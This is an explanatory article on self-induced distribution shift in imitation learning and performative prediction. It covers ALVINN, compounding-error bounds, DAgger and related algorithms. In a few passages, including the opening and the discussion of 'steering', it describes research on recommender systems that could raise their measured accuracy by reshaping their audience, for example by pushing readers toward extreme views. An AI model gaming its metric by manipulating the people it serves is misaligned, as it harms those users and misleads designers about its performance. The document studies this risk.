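# Self-induced distribution shift in imitation learning, performative prediction and auto-induced shift

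## How a deployed system changes the data it meets

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the data reaching a machine-learning system caused by the system's own use. Engineers fit a model to past examples and assume that later examples will come from the same source, in the same proportions. But a model that steers a vehicle, prices loans or fills a news feed has some influence over later examples, and that alone can make the assumption fail. Three bodies of research deal with the problem. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a machine copies an expert's recorded behaviour, encountered it in the 1980s. Performative prediction, a younger field, studies forecasts that alter the outcomes they forecast. Work on auto-induced distributional shift examines the incentive a learning algorithm may have to make its task easier by changing its data.

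The oldest case is driving. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) presented a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University from camera and laser readings. He warned that a network trained on real driving would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as examples of driving accurately. As he explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a human driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from a misaligned van and no examples of steering back. If the network errs slightly towards the verge when driving alone, the next camera image shows the road from an angle missing from the training data. The network's output is then little better than a guess, and a bad guess carries the van further out.

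Forecasts can affect borrowers in a similar way. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank estimates that a loan applicant has an elevated risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. The forecast contributes to the default but underestimates the risk, because it doesn't account for the higher rate. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that the bank might correct this underestimate by making its forecast conditional on the interest rate. They consider it harder to fix the problem that arises when applicants change their payment patterns to suit the model and the correlations in the old data stop holding.

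In recommender systems, the audience changes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score rises when the system gets better at predicting, but also when its audience becomes easier to predict. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which can raise accuracy and be mistaken for an improvement in the system.

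### Policies, episodes and expected cost

Imitation learning treats driving as a sequence of decisions and describes it in terms from the theory of Markov decision processes. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example the van's position, heading and speed and the road ahead, in enough detail that what happens next depends on nothing earlier. An *action* is what the system does in that state, such as turning the wheel by some angle. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The *expert* is also a policy, written π_E, and is usually a person but can be a planning program. A *demonstration* records the states the expert passed through and the expert's action in each. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H (T in many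 papers), is the number of decisions in it.

Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The *expected cost* of a policy, J(π), is the sum of these costs over the H steps of an episode, averaged over the random variation between episodes. If a drive consists of 1,000 steering decisions and a step costs 1 whenever the van is off the road, J(π) is the expected number of steps off the road. An imitator often has no access to these costs because nobody has assigned them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore minimise a substitute, such as how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, and then work out what a low value of the substitute implies for the true cost.

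Performative prediction has a simpler setup, with no episodes and only one prediction per case. A model with parameters θ (its adjustable numbers) takes the features x of a case, such as an applicant's finances, and predicts an outcome y, such as default. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is, and the model's *risk* on a distribution of cases is its average loss over that distribution.

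### What a supervised guarantee covers

Supervised learning fits a model to examples labeled with the right answer. Practitioners check the model by measuring its error on examples held out from training, and if that error is low, they expect it to be low on new examples too. This inference requires the new examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the old ones, a condition known as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Low error on the held-out examples does not guarantee low error on other distributions.

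An average error rate also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. A model with a 1% error rate may be wrong on random cases, or it may be wrong on every case of one rare type that makes up 1% of the data. If deployment then makes the rare type common, the error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed.

*Behavioral cloning* fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning, without further interaction, so the policy is tested only on states that the expert visits. The policy's own actions influence its later inputs, which breaks the i.i.d. condition. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe two ways this happens in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. The first is through the policy's effect on the world, as when turning the wheel changes a vehicle's position. The second is more direct, because designers often include the previous action among the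 policy's inputs. A human driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a policy can score very well on recorded driving by repeating the last action. If it brakes once by mistake in deployment, its next input includes "brake", and it keeps braking. Held-out recordings do not expose this fault because the previous action in them was always the expert's. Researchers call the resulting growth in loss *compounding error*.

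### External and self-induced shift

*Self-induced shift* is the part of the difference between training data and deployment data that the system itself causes. Other shift would have happened without the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor that engineers train on summer data and then use on snowy roads. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of both kinds. Patients grow older on average whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a predictive triage system may alter who arrives and when.

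Real deployments usually mix the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution at time t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying the model θ, P_t is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside part. At α_t = 0 the data depend wholly on the deployed model, and at α_t = 1 not at all. The bank only ever observes the mixture. If defaults rise in the year after it installs a model, the rise alone does not tell the bank whether to blame its own interest rates or a recession. The distinction matters for the remedy. Refitting the model to recent data deals with a recession for as long as conditions hold, but if the bank's rates caused the defaults, a refitted model brings new rates and may change the defaults again.

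### Covariate shift and concept shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, P(x), while the relation of outcome to input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now goes with a different outcome. Either can come from the system or from outside it. In the recommender case, Krueger and colleagues treat a change in who reads the site as covariate shift and a change in what a given reader likes as concept shift. Fybish and Susnjak give a clinical example of each. A triage system that changes the mix of arriving patients doesn't change what their symptoms mean medically. A model that predicts readmission may prompt the hospital to arrange follow-up care for a high-risk patient. If the care works, a patient with that same record is now less likely to return.

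The cloned driver suffers covariate shift. The views change, but the right way to steer from any given view does not, so an expert could still supply valid answers for the unfamiliar views. In the loan example, a surcharge leaves the applicant's record as it was but raises the chance of default, which is concept shift. An applicant who tidies up a payment record without becoming any safer changes both the mix of records and the default rate for a given record, because tidy records become more common and also go with more defaults than before. As *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes, the standard form of performative prediction allows deployment to change both the features and the conditional outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a special case, *outcome performativity*, in which only the outcome changes. For example, when a school district predicts which pupils are unlikely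 to graduate and spends more on them, their past grades stay the same but their prospects improve.

Outcomes can move towards a forecast or away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, contrast a video site, where recommending a video prominently makes the predicted click more likely, with a traffic service, where a forecast that a road will be empty draws drivers onto it. Fybish and Susnjak discuss mortality models, whose high forecasts can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the hospital's records will show a correct prediction. Accuracy after deployment is therefore poor evidence that a forecast did no harm. It can also mislead in the other direction, since the readmission model will look worse the better the follow-up care works.

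### The induced distribution

All of these cases have the same form. Deploying a system θ produces a distribution of data D(θ), called the *induced distribution*. The function that maps θ to D(θ) is called the *distribution map*.

For a policy, D(θ) is the distribution of the states that it visits. Ross and colleagues define it step by step. Let d_π^t be the distribution of states at step t if the policy π has made every decision up to then. Averaging over the episode gives

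d_π = (d_π^1 + d_π^2 + … + d_π^H) / H

and the expected cost J(π) is H times the average cost of π on states from d_π. The starting states are the same for every policy. From the second step onwards the distribution depends on the policy's earlier actions, so a long horizon leaves more room for d_π to move away from the expert's distribution, which is where the demonstrations came from.

For a predictive model, D(θ) is a distribution over pairs of features and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues interpret it causally, as the distribution one would observe after intervening to set the model to θ. They generally assume that whoever picks the model doesn't know the map from θ to D(θ). Without a good simulation, one then has to deploy θ and observe the resulting data to learn about D(θ). Similarly, one has to run a policy in an unfamiliar environment to find out which states it reaches.

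The notation makes some strong simplifications. It assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. It also leaves out the period of adjustment. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, while some environments take years to respond, and loan applicants learn only gradually what improves their chances under a lender's model. Writing D as a function of the parameters also suggests that people react to the parameters themselves, when most people know only the model's predictions. And the people affected may not be the ones who supply the data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) separates predictions that influence an app's existing users from predictions that influence all its potential users. This difference affects how much the first group's behaviour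 can reveal about the second.

### Three aims

Once the data depend on the system, the system can do well in more than one sense. In imitation learning, Ross and colleagues look for a policy that performs well on the distribution it induces, meaning that it has low loss on the states it visits itself. This optimisation is hard even when the loss on any fixed set of states is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), because adjusting the policy also changes the states.

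A designer may instead want a model that best fits the data it induces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that refitting it to data from its own deployment returns the same model. Stability is comparatively easy to check, but a different model might have a smaller loss on the data that it would induce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a stable model looks optimal on its own data even when another model would do better. For example, a bank's high interest rates might keep producing the defaults that its model forecasts, while the bank never tries the lower rates under which more customers would repay.

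The remaining aim is to choose the model with the induced distribution in view. Each candidate is then up for judgement on the data that it would itself bring about, and the *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest loss by that measure. On paper this is very close to the imitation objective. What differs is the expert, whose answer in a given state does not depend on the policy that led there. A forecaster has no such fixed reference, and a low loss can come about in more than one way. If φ is the model now in use, the loss of a new model θ splits into

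loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term *learning*, because the model predicts better under present conditions. They call reducing the bracket *steering*, because the gain comes from making people easier to predict. The optimum may involve any amount of either.

The three literatures also differ in when the shift happens. In imitation learning it builds up within a single episode while the policy stays fixed, in performative prediction it appears between one deployment and the next, and in the work on auto-induced shift it can continue while the learner is still training. Only imitation learning has an expert to consult, through recordings or in person. A lender has to wait to see which loans fail, and the learners that Krueger and colleagues study receive only a loss or a reward. The literatures also differ in whether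 the shift is wanted. Nobody wants a cloned driver to drift, but the school district makes its forecasts in order to change the outcome. For Krueger and colleagues, whether a shift is desirable depends on the purpose of the system. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on rewards, normally encourages it to change its future states for the better, but the designers of a news recommender do not want it to raise its accuracy by changing the readers. A collision alarm also makes its own predictions false when it works, but that shift is welcome because the designers wanted fewer collisions.

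## Cloned drivers and the quadratic error bound (1989–2010)

Pomerleau trained the first version of ALVINN on simulated roads, without a human driver. A computer generated 1,200 scenes in varied light and weather, each with the correct steering direction, and the trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at up to 3.5 miles per hour. Generating the scenes took about six hours of computing, and they didn't always resemble real roads. Pomerleau found that if the simulated curves were gentler than the real ones, the network performed poorly at sharp bends. Multi-lane roads and off-road driving would have needed a far more complicated scene generator, so he turned to training the network to imitate a human driver.

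Pomerleau describes the new scheme in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The computer shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, one for each of the network's 960 input units. These connect to five hidden units, which connect to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drives the van at about 4 miles per hour, the training program feeds the latest image to the network and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the person's current steering direction.

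### Recoveries that nobody demonstrates

Because good drivers rarely need to recover, recording more of their driving doesn't supply the missing examples of recovery. If the driver never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, even ten hours of recording contain no view from a metre off. If bad driving were recorded instead, the network would learn the wrong turns along with the recoveries. Pomerleau already had to stop the training set from filling up with moments when the human driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

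Pomerleau's solution was to generate the missing views in software. From each camera image, the software makes 14 more that show the road as if the van were shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees. It computes these views with perspective geometry, using the camera's known height and angle above the ground. Each new image also needs a new steering label, which comes from a simple geometric rule instead of the human driver. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and he computed the steering direction that would bring the displaced van to that same point. If the driver was going straight and the new image places the van a metre too far right, the new label is a turn to the left.

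The extra images also help with a second problem, which is that on a long straight stretch the network receives hundreds of nearly identical examples and loses its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 examples. Each new batch of 15 (the original image and its 14 variants) replaced 15 old examples that had similar steering directions, so a straight road could not displace all the examples of curves. About 50 rounds of training took five minutes. The network could then process 25 images a second and drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile on several kinds of road.

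The method depends on the designer knowing which views are missing. One network learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. On the way back, when the ditch was on the left, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined its hidden units and found that it had relied mainly on the ditch. Small shifts and rotations of the training images could not have prevented this because they never move the ditch to the other side. Passing cars caused similar trouble because hardly any appear in a four-minute training run. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, modelled the appearance of such rare scenes and added them to the training data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour. The ditch and the passing cars are external shift, since the van would have met them however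 well it steered. Drift from the centre of the lane is self-induced, and Pomerleau could correct for it in advance only because he could guess roughly where the van would end up.

### From imitation error to cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how bad the drift can get if nobody supplies the missing views, for any task with a fixed number of steps. It uses a *reduction*, which converts whatever error rate a supervised learner achieves into a guarantee about how well the policy performs when run.

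Suppose that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The *imitation error* ε is the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action, averaged over the H steps of an episode and measured on the states that the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, then

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ min(H, εH²)

The minimum includes H because the total cost over H steps, each with a cost of at most 1, cannot exceed H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the other term informally through the time of the first error. The argument becomes a proof if we imagine the clone and the expert driving identical vehicles side by side.

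Both vehicles start in the same state, and chance events such as gusts of wind affect them equally. As long as the clone has chosen the expert's action every time, the vehicles remain in the same state. The clone can therefore make its first error at step t only if it errs in the state that the expert reaches at step t. Call the probability of that ε_t. The probability of a first error at step t is at most ε_t, and adding up over the episode gives

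P(any error) ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_H = εH

Until the first error, the two vehicles incur the same cost. From then on, at most H steps remain, and on each, the clone's cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1. The expected excess cost is therefore at most εH × H = εH².

The proof can't assume anything about how the clone behaves after its first error, because ε was measured only on the expert's states and the clone may now be somewhere else. It therefore counts every remaining step as an error. If errors had no effect on later states, the clone would make εH errors on average, and with a loss of 1 per error the total would be εH. The additional factor of H in the bound comes from compounding.

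### How fast the loss can grow

Suppose that the clone departs from the expert with probability ε at every step, and that from its first error onwards every step costs 1. The expert's own cost is zero. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

εH + ε(1 − ε)(H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1) = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε

With ε = 0.001, or one departure in a thousand steps, this gives:

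| Horizon H | Independent errors, εH | Every step lost after the first error | Bound, min(H, εH²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4,008 | 5,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 makes the loss almost four times as large, while independent errors would only double it. In these short episodes the loss is about half the bound, because the first error is about equally likely at any step and so on average spoils half the episode. The growth becomes roughly linear in episodes much longer than 1,000 steps, the average time to the first error, because the clone is then lost nearly all the time and each further step adds about 1 to the loss.

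At ALVINN's 25 images a second, 1,000 steps is 40 seconds of driving. To guarantee an expected excess cost of at most 1 over those 40 seconds, the bound requires an error rate of one in a million, whereas one in a thousand would be enough if errors were independent.

### A process that reaches the bound

A process with three states shows that no proof can improve the εH² bound, even though the loss in the table stays below it. An episode begins at a junction, where a left turn leads to a road and a right turn leads to a ditch. The expert turns left. A vehicle stays in the road or the ditch once it enters. Steps on the road add no loss, while every step in the ditch adds a loss of 1, as does the turn into it.

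Another policy turns right at the junction with probability εH (assuming this is no more than 1) and otherwise always copies the expert. On the expert's states it can err at only one of the H steps, so its imitation error is εH/H = ε. A wrong turn costs H, so the expected cost is εH × H = εH², which equals the bound. This is twice the expected cost of the policy in the table, with the same ε, because all of the errors happen at the junction, where they add the most cost. Ross and colleagues give the cost in Ross and Bagnell's example as (1 − εH)J(π_E) + εH², which equals εH² when the expert's cost is zero.

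The damage doesn't have to be permanent for the loss to grow this way. Ross and colleagues credit Kääriäinen with an earlier example, from 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as input for the next. Trained with the correct previous output, it errs with probability ε. Run on its own outputs over a sequence of length H, it makes an expected

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

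mistakes. This is the count for a sequence of yes-or-no values in which one slip makes all later values wrong until another slip happens to put them right. With ε = 0.001 the formula gives 4.7 mistakes at H = 100 and 17.7 at H = 200, only slightly fewer than when every step after the first error is lost. A second slip could rescue the sequence, but at this error rate it seldom comes in time.

### What tightness means

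The junction example shows that no worst-case bound better than εH² follows from ε alone. It does not show that a learning algorithm would ever produce the policy in the example. A single demonstration reveals the right turn at the junction and the right action at every later step, so a learner that memorised it would never leave the road. Rajaraman and colleagues observe the same about Ross and Bagnell's example, where behavioral cloning has no excess cost after one expert trajectory. There, the analyst specified the badly performing policy and its error rate rather than obtaining them from a training procedure.

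Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, state that for some decision process, the worst-case ratio of excess cost to supervised error is at least of order H². They also point out that the number of demonstrations does not appear in the reduction. It affects the cost only through ε, so the bound alone doesn't determine how many demonstrations a task needs or whether another algorithm could do better with the same ones. The same group proved lower bounds that hold for every algorithm only later.

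But the εH² bound is the relevant one for someone who already has a cloned policy and its held-out error rate. A better guarantee requires more information, such as how the policy behaves on states it reaches itself.

### Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways of getting that information. In both, the learner gradually takes over from the expert during training, and the expert must stay available to give the correct action in the resulting states.

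*Forward training* learns a separate policy for each step of the episode. The first policy learns from the expert's actions in the starting states. It then runs for one step, the expert says what to do in the states it reaches, and the second policy learns from those answers. Running the first two policies in order produces the states for training the third, and so on until the final step, H. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states that it will encounter in deployment, because the policies before it are already fixed.

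The guarantee depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare the expert with the learned policies by swapping them in one step at a time, with the expert finishing the episode each time. A swap adds to the cost only if the new policy picks a different action from the expert, and then by at most μ. Over all H swaps this comes to

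J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ μεH

where ε is now the error on the learner's own states. If the expert can get back to normal driving within a few steps of any mistake, μ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to H. At the junction, however, a wrong turn costs H even if the expert takes over at once. There μ = H, the guarantee is again εH², and forward training gains nothing.

Forward training is hard to use in practice because it needs a separate policy for each step. ALVINN takes 90 seconds to drive half a mile at 20 miles per hour and processes 2,250 images in that time, so it would need 2,250 policies, trained strictly in order. The engineers can't stop training early, because the later steps would have no policy. Many tasks, including most drives, also have no fixed length.

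*SMILe*, short for Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning, doesn't need a fixed length. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), it adapts an earlier method called SEARN, with a simpler implementation and fewer demands on the expert. Training starts with a policy π_0 that asks the expert for every action and carries it out. In round n, the engineers run the current mixture π_(n−1), train a new policy π̂_n to imitate the expert on the states that come up, and add it to the mixture with a small weight taken from the expert's share:

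π_n = π_(n−1) + α(1 − α)^(n−1) (π̂_n − π_0)

At every step the mixture picks one of its members at random, and after n training rounds it picks the expert with probability (1 − α)^n. When training ends after N rounds, the engineers remove the expert and scale up the other members' weights to sum to 1.

A small α keeps each change small, so the states collected with one mixture are nearly the same as those the next one will visit. Ross and Bagnell proved that error grows near-linearly in H for some classes of problems, with α of order 1/H² and N of order H² log H. With α = 1/H², the newest policy has at most a 1/H chance of acting at all in an episode. After H² log H rounds, the expert's share is about 1/H, or roughly one action per episode, so removing the expert makes little difference.

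Ross and Bagnell tested their approach on two video games, the racing game Super Tux Kart with a human expert and Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert, and reported better performance than standard supervised training. But the settings in the proof require about 46,000 rounds for an episode of only 100 steps, ignoring constant factors, and each round needs new runs and new answers from the expert. The final controller switches at random among the policies in the mixture, and Ross and colleagues objected that this may make it unstable because some of the policies are worse than others. The policy with the largest weight is the first one added, an ordinary behavioral clone trained only on states the expert visited. The group's next algorithm, DAgger, still relied on an expert to label the learner's states but trained a single policy on all the data collected so far.

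## DAgger and learning from corrections (2011–2019)

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to avoid both the separate policies of forward training and the random switching in SMILe. The engineers first choose a class of candidate policies, such as all linear functions of a camera image. Training then runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task alone. The engineers record the states and the expert's actions and fit a first policy to them.
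2. In each later round i, the expert and the learner share the controls. At every step the system carries out the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's action otherwise.
3. The expert gives the correct action for every state visited, whichever action the system carried out.
4. The engineers add these labeled states to all the earlier data and fit the next policy to the whole collection.
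5. After N rounds, they test the policies on fresh episodes and keep the best one.

Suppose Pomerleau had trained ALVINN this way. In the second round, the van drifts towards the right-hand verge, and the person watching turns a spare steering wheel to the left. The spare wheel doesn't steer the van, but the next policy is trained on the correction. The van's own driving supplies the views that Pomerleau had to generate in software, so nobody has to guess beforehand which ones the training will require.

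In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the expert controls the system only in the first round but continues labeling after that. Ross and colleagues report that this version often performs best. Lowering β more gradually can still help, because the earliest policies make many mistakes and may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

### Regret

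The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, the theory of repeated decisions whose costs become known only afterwards. In round i, a learner picks a policy π_i. It then finds out the loss function ℓ_i for that round, which an opponent may have chosen to hurt it, and pays ℓ_i(π_i). The learner's average *regret* is the difference between what it paid per round and what the best fixed policy would have paid:

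regret_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

A *no-regret* algorithm brings this difference down to zero (or below) as N grows, whatever the losses are. Step 4 of DAgger is an algorithm called follow-the-leader, which always picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far. It has no regret if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. After many rounds, one more loss then hardly changes which policy minimizes the total, and the average regret shrinks roughly as 1/N.

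Ross and colleagues apply this to imitation by defining ℓ_i(π) as the average loss of π on the states that π_i visits. The learner then pays, in each round, the loss of its current policy on that policy's own states. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in the class on the data from all N rounds. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

(1/N) Σ [loss of π_i on its own states] = ε_N + regret_N

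Because the smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average, at least one of the N policies has a loss of at most ε_N + regret_N on the distribution it induces. The regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it applies even though the learner's own choices determine which states come up.

This calculation assumes that the learner takes every action. If the expert still takes some actions, the collected states differ slightly from the learner's own, but the effect on the average disappears with more rounds as long as β_i shrinks quickly enough.

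To get from imitation loss to cost, Ross and colleagues reuse the argument for forward training, in which the expert finishes the episode after each swap. Provided that the loss is never smaller than the probability of departing from the expert, the best of the N policies satisfies

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ μ ε_N H + a constant

once N is of order μH, ignoring logarithmic factors. The required number of rounds follows from the regret, which adds up to μH × regret_N to the cost. If regret_N is about 1/N, this addition stays bounded once N reaches μH.

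That result assumes unlimited data in every round. With only a few episodes per round, the proof requires on the order of μ²H² rounds, which is a million for μ = 1 and H = 1,000, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex. This holds for regularised linear regression, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the networks used in most later work.

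### What one mistake costs

The bound is linear in H only if μ, the limit on how much harm one wrong action can do, stays small as episodes get longer. Later papers, including *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022), call a task with such a limit μ-recoverable. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) gives a sufficient condition for recovery within k steps, which is that an arbitrary action followed by k − 1 expert actions leads to the same distribution of states as k expert actions.

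In an example adapted from Spencer and colleagues, a van is either on the road or on the verge, and every step that ends on the verge has a cost of 1. The expert holds the wheel straight on the road and steers back from the verge, which takes one step. A behavioral clone is trained only on the road, where it errs with probability ε. Once on the verge, it holds the wheel straight, as it learned to do on the road, and stays there. A DAgger policy is trained on labels for both places, so it learns to steer back. A step then ends on the verge only if the policy errs at that step. If it errs with probability ε in each place, the expected cost over H steps is exactly εH.

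The next table gives the expected cost for H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, along with two variations in which the verge is harder to leave.

| Cost of one wrong action, μ | Behavioral clone | Policy trained on its own states | Bound, μεH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (back in one step) | 368 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (back in ten steps) | 368 | about 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 (no way back) | 368 | 368 | 1,000 |

The corrections in the last row are useless because the van is already lost by the time the expert can give one. *Of Moments and Matching* proves more generally that if a mistake can cause a loss proportional to H, an error rate of κ on a single state may lead to a total loss of order κH², even with interactive feedback. To keep the loss linear in H, the learner would need an error rate that falls as episodes get longer.

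Researchers disagree about how often real tasks are recoverable. Ross and colleagues expect μ to be small in many cases. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue in *How to Guide Your Learner* (2023) that the condition often fails in risk-sensitive settings, where one bad action can do great damage. Both can be right on an ordinary road, depending on whether the wrong action is a slight drift or a turn into oncoming traffic. Since μ is the worst case over all states the policy reaches, a single dangerous stretch makes it large for the whole drive.

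*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) tries to estimate recoverability instead of assuming it. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict whether the learner could return to the expert's region from a given state, and collects new experience where the model predicts it could. These predictions correlated strongly with actual returns. Collecting data wherever the model was most uncertain worked early in training but gave worse results later.

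### The best policy in the class

The bound also depends on ε_N, the error of the best policy in the chosen class on all the states the learner encountered during training, including those its worst early versions reached. The proof does not guarantee that ε_N is small. Ross and colleagues get a strong result by assuming that for any distribution of inputs, some policy in the class achieves a low loss. If that assumption fails, DAgger still has no regret relative to the best policy in the class, but that policy is itself poor.

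Suppose gusts of wind sometimes push the van onto the verge, and its camera is too crude to tell road from verge. Every policy in the class must then take the same action in both places, and that action is wrong in one of them. If a third of the collected states are on the verge, the best policy errs on a third of the data. The guaranteed bound on expected excess cost is then μH/3, and more rounds of training won't lower it.

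*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) calls a problem *realizable* if the designers know in advance that the policy class contains the expert's policy, and *agnostic* otherwise. A class of policies that see only one forward-facing image is unlikely to contain the policy of a human driver who can look in the mirrors. A richer class is more likely to contain the expert's policy, but it also reduces ε on the expert's states, and so reduces the need for corrections. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 100 random 15-by-15 grid worlds, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalties. With a linear classifier, which could not represent the expert's policy, DAgger clearly beat ordinary demonstrations. With decision trees of depth 100, both methods reached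 the expert's performance at the same rate, an early sign that interaction does not always help.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three problems, with 20 rounds of training on each. The first was Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a screen image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images labeled with the human expert's steering.

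The behavioral clone did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. The SMILe policy still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15, far sooner than the worst-case theory suggests. At five images a second, those 15 laps come to about 50 minutes of a person's steering.

The second test used Super Mario Bros., in which Mario must jump over gaps and obstacles to reach the end of a stage. The expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. The learner received only features of recent images and of its own recent actions, and used four linear classifiers to decide which buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got on randomly generated stages that averaged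 about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

DAgger reached an average of 2,980 in its simplest version and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved every round. It outperformed SMILe and every tested setting of SEARN. The clone did much worse, often because Mario got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. Mario also got stuck in the early rounds of the simplest version of DAgger, which then collected a lot of nearly identical data from one spot. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is why it did slightly worse than the other version, in which an occasional action by the expert frees Mario and lets him reach more varied states.

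The third problem, handwriting recognition, has no physical environment. A program reads a word from left to right and, as in Kääriäinen's example, uses its prediction for each letter as an input when it classifies the next one. The dataset has about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. Classifying each character separately gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied during training, raised accuracy to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained on the program's own earlier predictions, reached 85.5%. The most aggressive version of SEARN did about as well here, although it had been unstable on Mario. Ross and colleagues attribute SEARN's better result here to the program's small influence on its own inputs, since its earlier output affects only the previous-letter input and not the image of the next character.

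The two games gave DAgger an advantage separate from its algorithm, because falling off a virtual track does no harm and a planning program can answer 100,000 questions, which would exhaust a person. Language-model developers have a similar advantage in on-policy distillation, where one model corrects text that another has written.

### AggreVaTe

DAgger counts all departures from the expert's action equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) uses the example of a road beside a cliff to show how this can go wrong. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert always recommends going straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore have a low imitation loss.

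Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), learns from the expert's *cost-to-go*, the expected cost of taking a given action in a given state and then letting the expert act for the rest of the episode. To collect one example, the learner drives until a randomly chosen step and tries an action. The expert then drives until the end, and the engineers record the cost from the trial action onwards. As in DAgger, they add the new examples to the old ones and train the next policy on all of them, but here they train it to choose actions with the lowest cost-to-go. An action that sends the car over the cliff has a very high cost-to-go even if the expert takes over afterwards, so the learner avoids it.

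For the best policy in the sequence, Ross and Bagnell prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + H (ε_class + regret_N) + a term that vanishes as N grows

Here ε_class is the expected extra cost-to-go, averaged over the collected states, when the best policy in the class chooses the action instead of always taking the one with the lowest cost-to-go. Harmless disagreements with the expert add nothing to ε_class, and μ no longer appears as a separate factor because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake.

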